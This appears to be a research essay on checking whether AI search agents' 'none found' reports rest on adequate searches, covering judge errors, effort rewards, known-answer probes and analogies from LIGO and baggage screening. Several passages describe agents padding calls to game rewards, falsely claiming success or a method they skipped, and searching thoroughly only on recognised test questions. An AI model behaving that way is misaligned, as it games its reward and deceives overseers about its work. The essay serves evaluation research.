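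However, the step-checking judge was bad at comparing the reply with the record. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to the reply in 50 runs. The judge caught it in all eight runs that used one wording, but in only one of the other 42 runs, which used three other wordings. In one case, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found the steps in order and declared the run clean with 92% confidence. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* likewise reports, based on 9,876 customer-service runs, that judges systematically miss false claims of success. A judge of null reports would have to make the same comparison to catch an agent that describes a search it never ran.

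The step-checking judge was also weaker on faults that nobody had planted. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 requests, and a rule-based checker flagged 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge caught six of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. A premature null result similarly offers a plausible ending after too little work. However, 13 cases is a small sample, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

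*Time to REFLECT* tests judges on the records of research agents. Each of its 472 pairs contains an original record and a copy with one planted fault. The fault is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools in 132 and in the final report in 200. Two annotators confirmed that each copy had the intended fault and the original did not. A judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if the original got the higher score.

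The best judge for each kind of fault passed on 45.7% of the reasoning pairs, 54.5% of the tool-use pairs and 47.5% of the report pairs. Chance is not 50% here, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge that gives every record the same mark would score zero. The task may be hard partly because one small fault barely affects the overall mark for a long record. Splitting the record into steps raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%.

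Some faults, such as shallow reflection or drifting off topic, are easier to see in the whole record. An inadequate search is probably one of these. None of the rewording agent's forty queries is wrong by itself, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing them. A judge of null reports may therefore need to check individual steps and then assess the search as a whole, though no experiment here has tested this.

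### Longer records, less reliable judges

A careful search usually leaves a longer record than a careless one, and judges seem to do worse on long records. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The analysis does not show that length itself was the cause, since longer runs may also involve harder tasks.

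If judges of null reports behaved the same way, a reward based on their verdicts would favour short searches. Suppose a judge approves 86% of adequate searches when the record is short and 35% when it is long. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every approved null would then average 0.86 for an adequate short search and 0.35 for an adequate long one.

Developers sometimes correct for a judge's mistakes by measuring its error rates once, on a sample that humans have labelled. If the judge approves a share p of an agent's runs, recognises a share s of successes and rejects a share t of failures, the corrected success rate is

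(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This correction gives wrong rates when agents leave different kinds of records. Suppose the labelled sample gave s = 0.7 and t = 0.9, and two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The judge approves 86% of successes for the first agent, which leaves short records, but only 35% for the second, which leaves long ones. It still rejects 90% of failures for both. It therefore approves 55.6% of the first agent's runs and 25% of the second's, and the corrected rates are 76% and 25%. In a simulation with four agents by Ameur and colleagues, the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts.

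Their remedy is for humans to check a random sample of each agent's runs. Let m be the predicted chance that a run succeeded, based on the judge's verdict and features such as the record's length. Let Y be the human verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) and φ the known probability that a human checks the run. The estimated success rate is the average over all runs of

m + (R/φ)(Y − m)

where R is 1 if a human checked the run and 0 if not. If humans check one run in ten, each error they find in a prediction counts ten times, to stand in for the runs nobody checked. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. In the simulation, it kept the largest average error for any agent below 0.3 percentage points, compared with 24.5 for the single correction.

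A developer can use random checks like these to estimate how often an agent's null reports follow an adequate search. The checks do not make the verdict on any one report more reliable, so a user with a single "none found", or a training procedure that has to score each rollout, still depends on a judge that may be wrong.

### What no record can show

A complete search record shows which queries the agent sent, but even a perfect reader may not be able to tell from it whether they were well chosen, because that depends on which queries would have worked. The failed synonyms in the SilentProbe runs all looked sensible, and only someone who knew the service's own term could have spotted the mistake.

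The record also shows what text the model received, but not whether the model understood it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 16.8% of the defects for which every necessary line was in their context. A model's written reasoning may offer clues, but as Mohammadi notes, it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The record also can't show what lay outside the sources searched, such as a third trial registry. An expert reader might notice the omission, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the record. A large number of queries doesn't resolve these problems, particularly if agents can pad their records to look diligent. Estimating the detection probability still requires testing agents on questions with planted answers.

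## Measuring search effort without rewarding padding

An effort check tests whether the search behind a null report was large and varied enough to support it. Software can compute several possible measures from the search record: the number of searches, the number of distinct sources, the drop in new results from one query to the next, and estimated coverage, the share of relevant sources that the search examined. If a measure feeds into a reward, the agent will learn to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

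The table gives made-up figures for the three agents that looked for a trial of drug A against drug B in children. Each query returns ten pages. The last row shows how many of 20 other trials of either drug in children, all known beforehand, appeared in each agent's results.

| | Two-query agent | Rewording agent | Four-source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Sources searched | 1 | 1 | 4 |
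| Different pages returned | 17 | 30 | 90 |
| New pages from the last query | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Known related trials found | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

### Number of searches

The rewording agent scores far higher on number of queries, and real agents reword in much the same way. Yang and colleagues hid the passage that gives the nickname Colin Kaepernick preferred as a child, then asked agents for the nickname. Search-R1 sent three variants of "Colin Kaepernick preferred nickname" and then hedged without clearly abstaining. The agent trained with EchoSpec also sent three queries, but these retrieved different biographical passages, and it abstained when none of them gave the nickname.

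*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward that doesn't penalize unnecessary calls can lead an agent to make far more calls than it needs. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools such as a molecular-weight lookup. Each question came with a reference list of the necessary calls, 3.15 on average. In one version of the training, the reward was the share of those calls that the agent made with the right arguments, with no penalty for further calls. After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, and 97% of episodes ended without an answer because the agent had used up its allowance. It had also called 98% of the tools on the reference lists, the highest recall of any reward in the comparison, though not always with the right arguments.

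That reward encouraged padding because it didn't penalize extra calls, even though it gave no credit for them. An agent that is unsure which calls are on the list can only gain by trying more. Rewarding each call directly would give it an even stronger reason to pad.

The remedy was to add precision to the reward. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the reference list. If the agent makes all three calls on the list plus fifteen others, recall is 1 but precision is only 3/18, and their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.29. With an F1 reward, the agent averaged 3.06 calls per question, 1.1% of them repeats, and always finished. But precision requires a reference list, and nobody can list the right queries for finding a trial that may not exist.

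A developer could instead require a minimum number of searches. Yang and colleagues tested this with the false claims they had planted in the search index, eight copies for each question. They counted how often Search-R1 gave the false answer to questions it had answered correctly before the copies were added. Normally it stopped after about two searches and gave the false answer 64.4% of the time. When it had to search at least three times before answering, it reached the true passage in 29.5% of attempts instead of 14.0%, but it still gave the false answer 55.5% of the time. The EchoSpec agent made fewer searches than Search-R1 did with the three-search minimum and reached the true passage slightly less often (25.8%), but it gave the false answer only 28.9% of the time.

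This is partly because agents spend additional searches confirming an answer they already have. One question asked who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*. The planted copies named Tim Hanseroth, but the right answer was his twin, Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1's second query was "Tim Hanseroth". It found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name. That query counts as a search, but it had little chance of exposing the error.

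Requiring more searches did not produce null reports either. When Yang and colleagues hid the evidence, Search-R1 abstained on only 0.1% of the questions despite the three-search minimum. Doubling the maximum from four searches to eight had even less effect, raising Search-R1's average on ordinary questions only from 2.52 to 2.71 searches.

### Bonuses that depend on a right answer

Another way to discourage padding is to pay for effort only when it leads to a good answer. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted their agent to keep searching, because a search engine may not return the crucial page until the agent finds the right wording. A judge gives each answer a mark y between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.25. For a rollout with N tool calls, the main parts of the reward are

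accuracy reward = 0.9y

effort bonus = min(0.005N, 0.15) × accuracy reward

A fully correct answer scores 0.9, plus a bonus of 0.045 if it took ten calls or 0.135 if it took thirty or more. A wrong answer gets no bonus, regardless of the number of calls.

Unfortunately, an honest null earns no bonus either. If the reference answer names a trial, "none found" gets y = 0, and multiplying that by effort still gives zero, so the four-source agent gets the same reward as the two-query agent.

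A developer could add questions whose reference answer is "no such trial exists". All three agents would then get y = 1, with bonuses of 0.009 for the two-query agent, 0.054 for the four-source agent and 0.135 for the rewording agent. The accuracy condition would no longer filter out padding, because an agent can report a correct null however it searched. Nong and colleagues also subtract 0.05 for each detected repetition, up to 0.5, which would help if the detector counted forty rewordings as repetitions.

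The cap is also weaker than it looks, because the training method divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose half the rollouts in a group are fully correct after ten calls and the other half after eleven. The rewards differ by only 0.0045, but after standardisation the longer rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Training can therefore reinforce some correct rollouts over others because they made a single extra call.

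It is hard to say how much the bonus contributed in practice, because Nong and colleagues kept it in every version they compared. Their 9-billion-parameter agent scored 51.1% on the XBench search benchmark before training and 59.8% after. With the same bonus, the agent averaged 54.9 tool calls when the software removed old search results from its context and 29.5 when it kept them. Calls beyond the thirtieth earned nothing, so the bonus cannot be the whole reason for the longer searches.

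*SAAS* has the opposite aim of stopping agents from searching more than they need to. For each question, the model produces some rollouts with search and some without. If at least two rollouts without search are correct, the method treats search as unnecessary, and correct rollouts lose reward for every search they make. If no rollout without search is correct but some with search are, the correct rollout with the fewest searches sets the minimum. For example, if the correct rollouts use two, three and five searches, the one with five loses reward for three excess searches.

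When no rollout is right, SAAS marks the question "undetermined" and applies no search penalty. This is sensible, but the estimate of how much searching is enough comes from successful searches. It is therefore missing whenever the answer cannot be found.

Adding "no such trial exists" to the answer key would make matters worse. All three agents would be marked correct, the minimum would be two queries, and the four-source agent would be penalized for ten excess queries. If two rollouts without search also guessed that no trial exists, SAAS would classify the question as needing no search. Unlike a correct name or date, a correct null is no evidence that the agent had enough information.

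### Searching too long

In the SAAS experiments, when the reward depended only on the final answer, the share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence rose to about 50%. With a fixed penalty for searching, the agent cut necessary searches too, its accuracy fell, and training collapsed at around step 250. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3%, so any fixed search quota would soon have been out of date.

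More searching can also make agents less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With a search tool, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When they raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy peaked at a limit of around seven, while its abstention kept getting worse.

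Unlike the drug question, these questions are unanswerable because they ask about the future, assume something false or leave out necessary details, so an agent could often recognise the problem before searching. The models are also old. Still, the results are a reason against requiring a simple minimum number of searches, because an agent would have to keep searching even when the answer doesn't exist yet, as with the winner of the 2030 World Cup.

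Xie and colleagues propose tokens per correctness as a measure of waste. It is the sum of the tokens the model generated, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search, divided by the number of correct responses. Suppose there is no trial of A against B, so all three nulls are correct. Searches alone would add 1,000 to the total for the two-query agent, 6,000 for the four-source agent and 20,000 for the rewording agent. The measure reveals the rewording agent's waste, but it gives the best score to the two-query agent's premature null.

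### Distinct sources

Counting sources gives a better ranking, with four for the four-source agent and one for each of the others.

An agent can use several sources unequally, so a measure of spread may be more informative than a count. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, use normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

where p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools available. H is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1 if the calls are spread evenly over all of them. Suppose the three agents had a web search, two trial registries and two literature databases. The two-query agent and the rewording agent would both score 0, and the four-source agent, with three queries to each of its sources, would score 0.86.

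Ma and colleagues used this measure, H, to track agents during training. H fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent, meaning that the agent came to rely on fewer tools. They call this one form of "tool-call hacking". In the other form, the agent calls a tool but its reasoning does not depend on the result.

Any reward for spreading searches across sources can be exploited by an agent that makes calls only to raise its score. The agent could send one careless query to each of the five tools and score a perfect 1, ahead of the agent that used four sources. Counting sources can also overstate variety if one database copies its records from another.

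Ma and colleagues try to make agents use what they retrieve. After every tool result, the agent must state whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the relevant items. They then alter the cited evidence during training and reward the agent if it becomes less confident that the evidence was helpful. This makes sense when the search finds an answer, but a search that ends in an honest null returns mostly unhelpful results. A step that states "not helpful" and cites nothing gets the full citation score. This score is averaged over the steps, so padding doesn't raise it, but an agent can earn the maximum with a single query followed by "not helpful".

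### New results per query

The rewording agent's forty queries returned 400 results but only 30 different pages. Rewarding agents for new pages instead of queries would therefore remove most of its reward for padding. But an agent could still get ten new pages from an unrelated query about football. The software would have to count only relevant pages, and a search for something that doesn't exist may turn up very few.

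A fall in new results shows that one kind of query has stopped finding new material in one source, but not what a different query or source would return. If developers used the fall to decide when a search is complete, the rewording agent would have the strongest case for stopping, because its last query returned nothing new, while the four-source agent was still finding a page or two. The number of new results also depends on the search software. Yang and colleagues had theirs withhold passages the agent had already seen, so that later queries would return new ones.

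A run of useless results is a good reason to leave a source, but agents seldom act on it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that required two linked facts and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. When asked in a separate prompt whether each result was useful, the agents correctly called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

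Giving the agents more information did not reliably help. When the prompt stated the limit on actions, the smaller models searched until they reached it, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their calls to the broken tool without improving their answers. Showing the agents a running count of useless results didn't make them stop. A software rule that forced a final answer after five consecutive useless results did work.

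For a null report, such a rule should probably send the agent to another source before allowing a final answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tested agents with a working backup tool. Two of the Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had made the switch by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. On the drug question, a forced switch would have ended the rewording agent's first search early and might have led to a better one. Stopping that agent after five queries without a switch would have saved money but left its null result as weak as before.

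*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei's cloud division, describes training a search agent when many of its rollouts overran the context window because of repetitive searches that found little. The developers penalised redundant calls rather than ignoring those rollouts in training, which would also have thrown away long but useful searches. They also added a reward based on the number of turns, which discourages both very short and very long rollouts. It starts at −1 for no turns and rises to 0 at a first threshold, to prevent premature answers. This reward depends only on length, so an agent could pad a two-query search until it reached the preferred range.

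### Paying for relevant pages

EchoSpec's bonus for retrieving relevant passages, which the developer must know in advance, is

0.3 × (E + 0.5 × B)

where E is 1 if the agent retrieved the passage that states the answer and 0 if not, and B is the share of the linking articles it retrieved. To learn where a film's director was born, for example, an agent may first need the article that names the director. Reaching everything earns 0.45 on top of the reward for the final response, whether the agent then answers or abstains.

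Under this scheme, a null result earns more reward after a good search than after a poor one. When Yang and colleagues hide the answer passage, an agent that abstains immediately earns 1, while one that first retrieves all the linking articles earns 1.15. Retrieving the same page again adds nothing, so an agent can't raise its reward just by rewording its queries.

Like the chemistry reward that led to padding, this bonus measures recall and doesn't penalize extra calls. But EchoSpec's agents could do little padding because the software stopped them after four searches. An agent allowed hundreds of searches might need a further safeguard.

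The evidence that the bonus helps is mixed. In the standard version of EchoSpec, where the warm-up examples came from a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the bonus made no clear difference. Agents reached the true passage past the eight false copies in 26.2% of attempts without the bonus and 25.8% with it. When the 7-billion-parameter model supplied its own warm-up examples, the bonus raised this figure from 20.5% to 23.5%. It also reduced how often the agent followed the false claim, from 56.0% to 51.5% of cases. But agents abstained less often on questions with hidden evidence when trained with the bonus (36.9% against 43.1%). These comparisons rest on one to three training runs each, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Good warm-up examples may have already taught the agent most of what the bonus rewards.

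### Estimating what a search missed

Smyth and colleagues could calculate coverage exactly, but lawyers and medical reviewers often have to estimate it because they don't know in advance which documents are relevant.

One of their methods is the elusion test. Reviewers draw a random sample from the documents that the search left out, read it, and count the relevant ones. If a share r of the sample is relevant and the search left out N documents, it missed about N × r relevant ones, and

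coverage = found / (found + N × r)

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate language models, used this approach to check its keyword search. A language model classified a random sample of 9,815 papers from a pool of 132,899 on related topics that the search had not returned. From this sample, the auditors estimated that the pool contained about 4,761 relevant papers. The search had found 7,138 comparable papers, so it covered roughly 60% of the estimated total of 11,899.

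Documents that several screeners have rejected may be worth sampling too. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and on a second look, two of the 13 were worth reading in full.

The elusion test is good at estimating how many documents a search missed when it missed many, but it is a poor way to look for a single trial. A random sample of 9,815 from 132,899 papers has only a 7% chance of including any particular one. Even if that sample had contained nothing relevant, the pool could still have held up to about 40 relevant papers at the usual 95% confidence level. A user who wants to know whether one trial exists needs a much lower limit. The web also has no natural pool to sample from, though a trial registry does.

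Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one searcher finds 20 relevant trials, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first searcher found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If that is also the first searcher's share of all relevant trials, the total is 20/0.8 = 25. In general,

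estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searchers found and m is the number they share. Together the two searchers have 23 different trials, so about two are still missing.

The estimate assumes that the searchers work independently and that all trials are equally easy to find. If both use the same search engine, they will tend to find the same easy trials, and the estimated total will be too low. For example, two runs of the rewording agent might each find the same five related trials. The formula would then give a total of 5 × 5/5 = 5, and coverage would look complete even though 15 others exist.

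Agents may not carry out a capture–recapture estimate even when their instructions call for one. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to use this method to estimate how many valuable documents a set of sources held, allowing for duplicates. The agent named the method in its report but instead scaled up from a small sample, and it didn't use the document fingerprints it needed to measure overlap. A corrected run produced a better estimate, but the extra measurement used up budget and lowered the efficiency part of the score. A reward that penalises every extra call may therefore discourage agents from checking their coverage.

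For a null report, capture–recapture breaks down completely. If two searchers both find nothing, the formula gives 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

With three zeros, this gives a total of 0. Two searchers who never started would get the same result, so it does not prove that no trial exists.

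### Testing coverage on related items

The overlap between two empty searches gives no information about coverage, so coverage has to be estimated from related items that are known to exist. In the drug example, these are the 20 other trials of either drug in children. The four-source agent's results contained 18 of them, which suggests a detection probability of about 0.9 for trials of that kind. The rewording agent's results contained five, and the two-query agent's contained four. Sending one careless query to each source or forty versions of one phrase would not raise this figure much. The estimate is rough because there are only 20 trials, and finding 18 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

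Literature reviews already use such checks. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an expanded search recovered 145 of 146 studies already known to be eligible. The review notes that this is not an independent test, because the search terms were chosen with the help of studies that earlier searches had missed. An agent that could see the list of 20 trials could likewise search for them by name and get a perfect score without getting better at finding unknown trials, so the list has to stay hidden until the search is over.

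The choice of items also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) checked its search against the reference lists of two earlier surveys, and describes the result as relative recall rather than the share of all relevant work. Somebody has already found the items on such lists, so they are probably easier to find than items everybody has missed. A small unpublished trial of A against B may be harder to find than any of the 20 trials in the test.

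## Test questions whose answer is known to exist

The 20 related trials show how much of the relevant material a search returned. But an agent can get the right page in its results and still fail to open it, misread it or leave it out of the report. To test the whole process, from query to report, a developer can ask questions known to have answers and count how often the agent reports finding nothing.

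A question whose answer is known to exist is one kind of known-answer probe, meaning a question whose correct outcome the examiner knows and the agent does not. An examiner might pick a real trial of drug C against drug D in children, confirm that a person can find it with the agent's search tools, and ask the agent whether any such trial exists. If the agent answers "none found", the examiner knows it missed the trial. The share of these probes on which the agent finds the answer estimates its detection probability, d, for questions of that kind. The planted defects in OverclaimBench served the same purpose for file reviews.

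Probes distinguish the three agents that looked for a trial of A against B. With the detection probabilities assumed earlier (0.2, 0.25 and 0.9), the two-query agent would miss about 80 of 100 probes, the rewording agent about 75 and the four-source agent about 10.

### How probes change the incentive

Suppose a share ε of the questions are probes and the agent can't tell which. A find earns w1 on any question. A null earns w0 on an ordinary question but costs a penalty P on a probe. An agent that reports a null straight away gets, on average,

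(1 − ε)w0 − εP

An agent that searches gets

(1 − ε)[πd·w1 + (1 − πd)w0] + ε[d·w1 − (1 − d)P] − c

Searching pays if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

(1 − ε)πd(w1 − w0) + εd(w1 + P) ≥ c

The first term is the old gain from searching, slightly reduced because fewer questions are ordinary. The second term comes from the probes and does not depend on π. Probes therefore give the agent a reason to search even when the answer to an ordinary question is almost certainly "no", the case where a fixed null reward did the most damage.

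In the earlier example, with π = 0.1, d = 0.8, w1 = 1, w0 = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the gain from searching was only 0.04, which is less than c, so the agent did better not to search. If one question in ten is a probe and P = 1, the gain rises to 0.036 + 0.16 = 0.196, which is more than c, so the agent does better to search. A probe share of about 4% would be enough to make searching the better choice.

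Probes also affect when the agent stops. Without them, an agent that started at π = 0.5, with a 0.3 chance of success and 0.05 deducted per query, stopped after two queries when the reward for a null was 0.5. With the same probes and penalty, the fifth query is worth 0.053, which exceeds the deduction, and the sixth is worth 0.040, which doesn't. The agent therefore sends five queries, as many as when a null had no reward, and it still gets 0.5 for a null on an ordinary question.

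A diligent agent with d = 0.8 still fails one probe in five, and the penalties lower its reward by an average of 0.02 per question. A penalty may therefore fall on a good search that was unlucky, so probes make the reward fair only on average over many questions.

The calculation also assumes that training preserves the size of each reward, but standard GRPO does not. Suppose the developer deducts 0.1 for searching. On an ordinary question with no answer, rollouts that searched earn 0.4 and rollouts that didn't search earn 0.5. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this gap of 0.1 produces about as large an advantage as the gap of nearly 2 between finding and missing the answer on a probe. Ordinary questions are nine times as common as probes, so training could push the agent away from searching despite the probes. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard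 deviation, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this. No experiment described here has trained a research agent with this mixture, so the inequality remains a prediction.

### How many probes it takes

If an agent's true detection probability is 0.9, it gets through n independent probes without a miss with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, where it is 4.7%. A developer therefore needs 29 probes without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that d is at least 0.9. In general, the number is the smallest n for which

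n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(d)

which gives 59 probes for d = 0.95 and 299 for d = 0.99.

Even a good agent would usually fail this test, since one with d = 0.95 has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 probes without a miss. If the developer decides in advance to allow one miss, the required number of probes rises to 46.

The result is an average over the kinds of question in the sample. An agent might find every trial in an English-language registry and none in a Japanese one, so a claim about any one kind needs its own set of test questions. Failures among the 29 attempts must also be independent. If all the answers are in one database, a single unnoticed filter could hide them all, and a perfect score would mostly show that the database was working at the time.

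### Ringers in distributed computing

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they began paying strangers to run computations on the strangers' own machines. Some of these computations search a huge range of inputs for the one that produces a given output under a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An organiser divides the range among many participants. Almost all of them will search their part and honestly report that they found nothing, so a participant can skip the search, make the same report and still be paid.

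*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes schemes against this kind of cheating that add very little overhead. In the "ringers" scheme, the organiser secretly picks several inputs from each participant's part of the range, computes their outputs and sends these along with the real target. The participant has to return the input that produces each output. A participant that has covered only half of its part finds all of five ringers with a probability of 1 in 32. One that has skipped a tenth finds all of 29 with a probability of 4.7% (0.9²⁹).

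A participant that knows the number of ringers could stop once it has found them all. To prevent this, Golle and Mironov also describe bogus ringers, which have no match in the participant's part, so the participant cannot tell when it has found all the real ones.

The scheme works so well because the organiser has a complete list of the places to search, can pick ringers from it at random, and can make a ringer look exactly like the real target. But someone testing a research agent cannot list the whole web, and a page they plant may look planted.

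### False signals at LIGO

LIGO, a pair of American detectors built to pick up gravitational waves from events such as colliding black holes, had found none by 2010. Its scientists and those of the Virgo detector in Italy had agreed to a blind test in which a few members would secretly add false signals to the data and seal the details in an envelope. The number of false signals could be zero, so the analysts could not infer from the test that the data contained one.

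On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared. According to LIGO, the teams calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. In March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

The analysts passed the test, but the examiners had made mistakes in setting it. They had meant to simulate a neutron star and a black hole, but old software distorted the false signal, so the analysis pointed to two black holes in the wrong part of the sky. A similar mistake in a research agent's answer key would penalise the agent for a correct answer.

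A previous test had exposed a weakness in the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes a false signal that arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at one detector. A data-quality rule rejected that period, so the signal did not make the main list of candidates. The team had planned a second look at rejected periods, but the examiners revealed the answer before it took place. The second look later found the signal, but nobody could be certain how the analysts would have treated it if they had not known the answer.

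A few secret signals test the people and procedures, but they are too few to measure d. For that, the analysts add large numbers of simulated signals and count how many the software recovers. This lets them attach a number to a null result. If mergers happen at a rate R, and the search can detect them throughout a volume V for a time T, the chance of seeing none is e^(−RVT). This falls to 10% when RVT = 2.303, so after a search that finds nothing,

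R ≤ 2.303 / VT

with 90% confidence. The limits from the 2010 search were still more than ten times higher than optimistic predictions of the merger rate. The null was honest, and it was also weak, because the detectors could easily have missed everything that theorists expected.

### Threat images in baggage screening

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun in a passenger's bag. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test. The airport records the share of these images each screener detects. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

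The main reason for these images is that people often miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and gave up sooner. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional training did not prevent the effect.

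Probes can reduce these misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T, and another block that added 50 extra trials to the same number of ordinary ones. For about half of the students, the extra trials were probes scattered through the block, which all contained a T and were followed by feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the block included extra trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

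Inserting test images does not always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

### When agents recognise the probes

Threat images do not always look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one European airport. After a correction for oversampling missed images, 34% showed either a visible fault, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

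Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the threat images. If they recognised some by their faults, that figure overstates how well they would detect a real weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for the faults instead of the weapons.

A research agent could learn similar signs. A planted page might have no links from other sites, or describe a drug that appears nowhere else. In the inequality, an agent that recognises a share ρ of the probes can search on those and skip the search on everything else. Searching the remaining questions then pays only if

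(1 − ε)πd(w1 − w0) + ε(1 − ρ)d(w1 + P) ≥ c(1 − ερ)

With the numbers used above, this fails once ρ exceeds 0.64. An agent that recognised three probes in four would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly only when it recognised a test. Its detection rate would be 0.8 on the probes it recognised and close to zero on real questions.

The best way to keep an agent from recognizing test questions is to ask about real items, phrase the questions as users would, and mix them in with users' questions. A real trial registered last week has the same formatting and the same kind of links as any other. LIGO followed the same principle by physically moving its detector's mirrors, so that a false signal passed through the instrument like a real one.

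Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, discusses a related device, the canary. In one version, an examiner deliberately puts a wrong answer in the key. An agent that reasons normally would not give that answer, so an agent that does may have gained access to the key. Wahi treats a match as a reason to investigate, because it could also come from coincidence or a bug. Wahi also notes that an agent that cheats selectively may avoid the canaries. A clean result on probes has the same limitation, since an agent may behave well only on questions that look like tests.

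Wahi also recommends keeping canaries out of the main score, because rewarding deliberately wrong answers would corrupt it. Probes with genuine answers do not have this problem, since they are ordinary tasks with known solutions. But once probes contribute to a reward, the agent adapts to them, and its success on them no longer gives an independent estimate of d. A developer who wants to both reward success on probes and estimate d needs two sets of probes, one for training and one that never influences training.

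### Probes that are easier than real questions

Like the 20 related trials, these test questions tend to be easier than the questions users care about. Larger models may also be able to answer them from training data without searching. In that case, a correct answer is evidence about the search only if the record shows that the agent retrieved the page.

Difficulty can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent finds 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the probes are easy, it scores 84%. If only 30% of the real questions are easy, its detection probability on those is

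0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

With a prior probability of π = 0.5 that the trial exists, a null result would lower that probability to 0.14 if the probe score were right, but the true figure is 0.30.

The 2010 gravitational-wave search corrected for this by weighting each simulated signal in proportion to the cube of its distance. Simulated signals can come from any distance, but most real ones would come from far away, where they are harder to detect. A developer can do something similar by sorting probes into difficulty levels, measuring d at each level and weighting the results by how common each level is among users' questions. These weights are guesses, though, because nobody knows how hard it would be to find a trial that may not exist.

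Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained language models to memorise made-up 16-character codes and then to refuse to reveal them. They tested 48 combinations of a code and a model with all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, and 30 combinations leaked the code at least once. With these complete results, they could calculate what a smaller audit would have missed. A random selection of 256 prompts would find no leak in 41% of the 30 leaking cases. Most of these misses came from the 13 hardest cases, in which seven prompts or fewer produced the code. Where only one prompt did, an auditor would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

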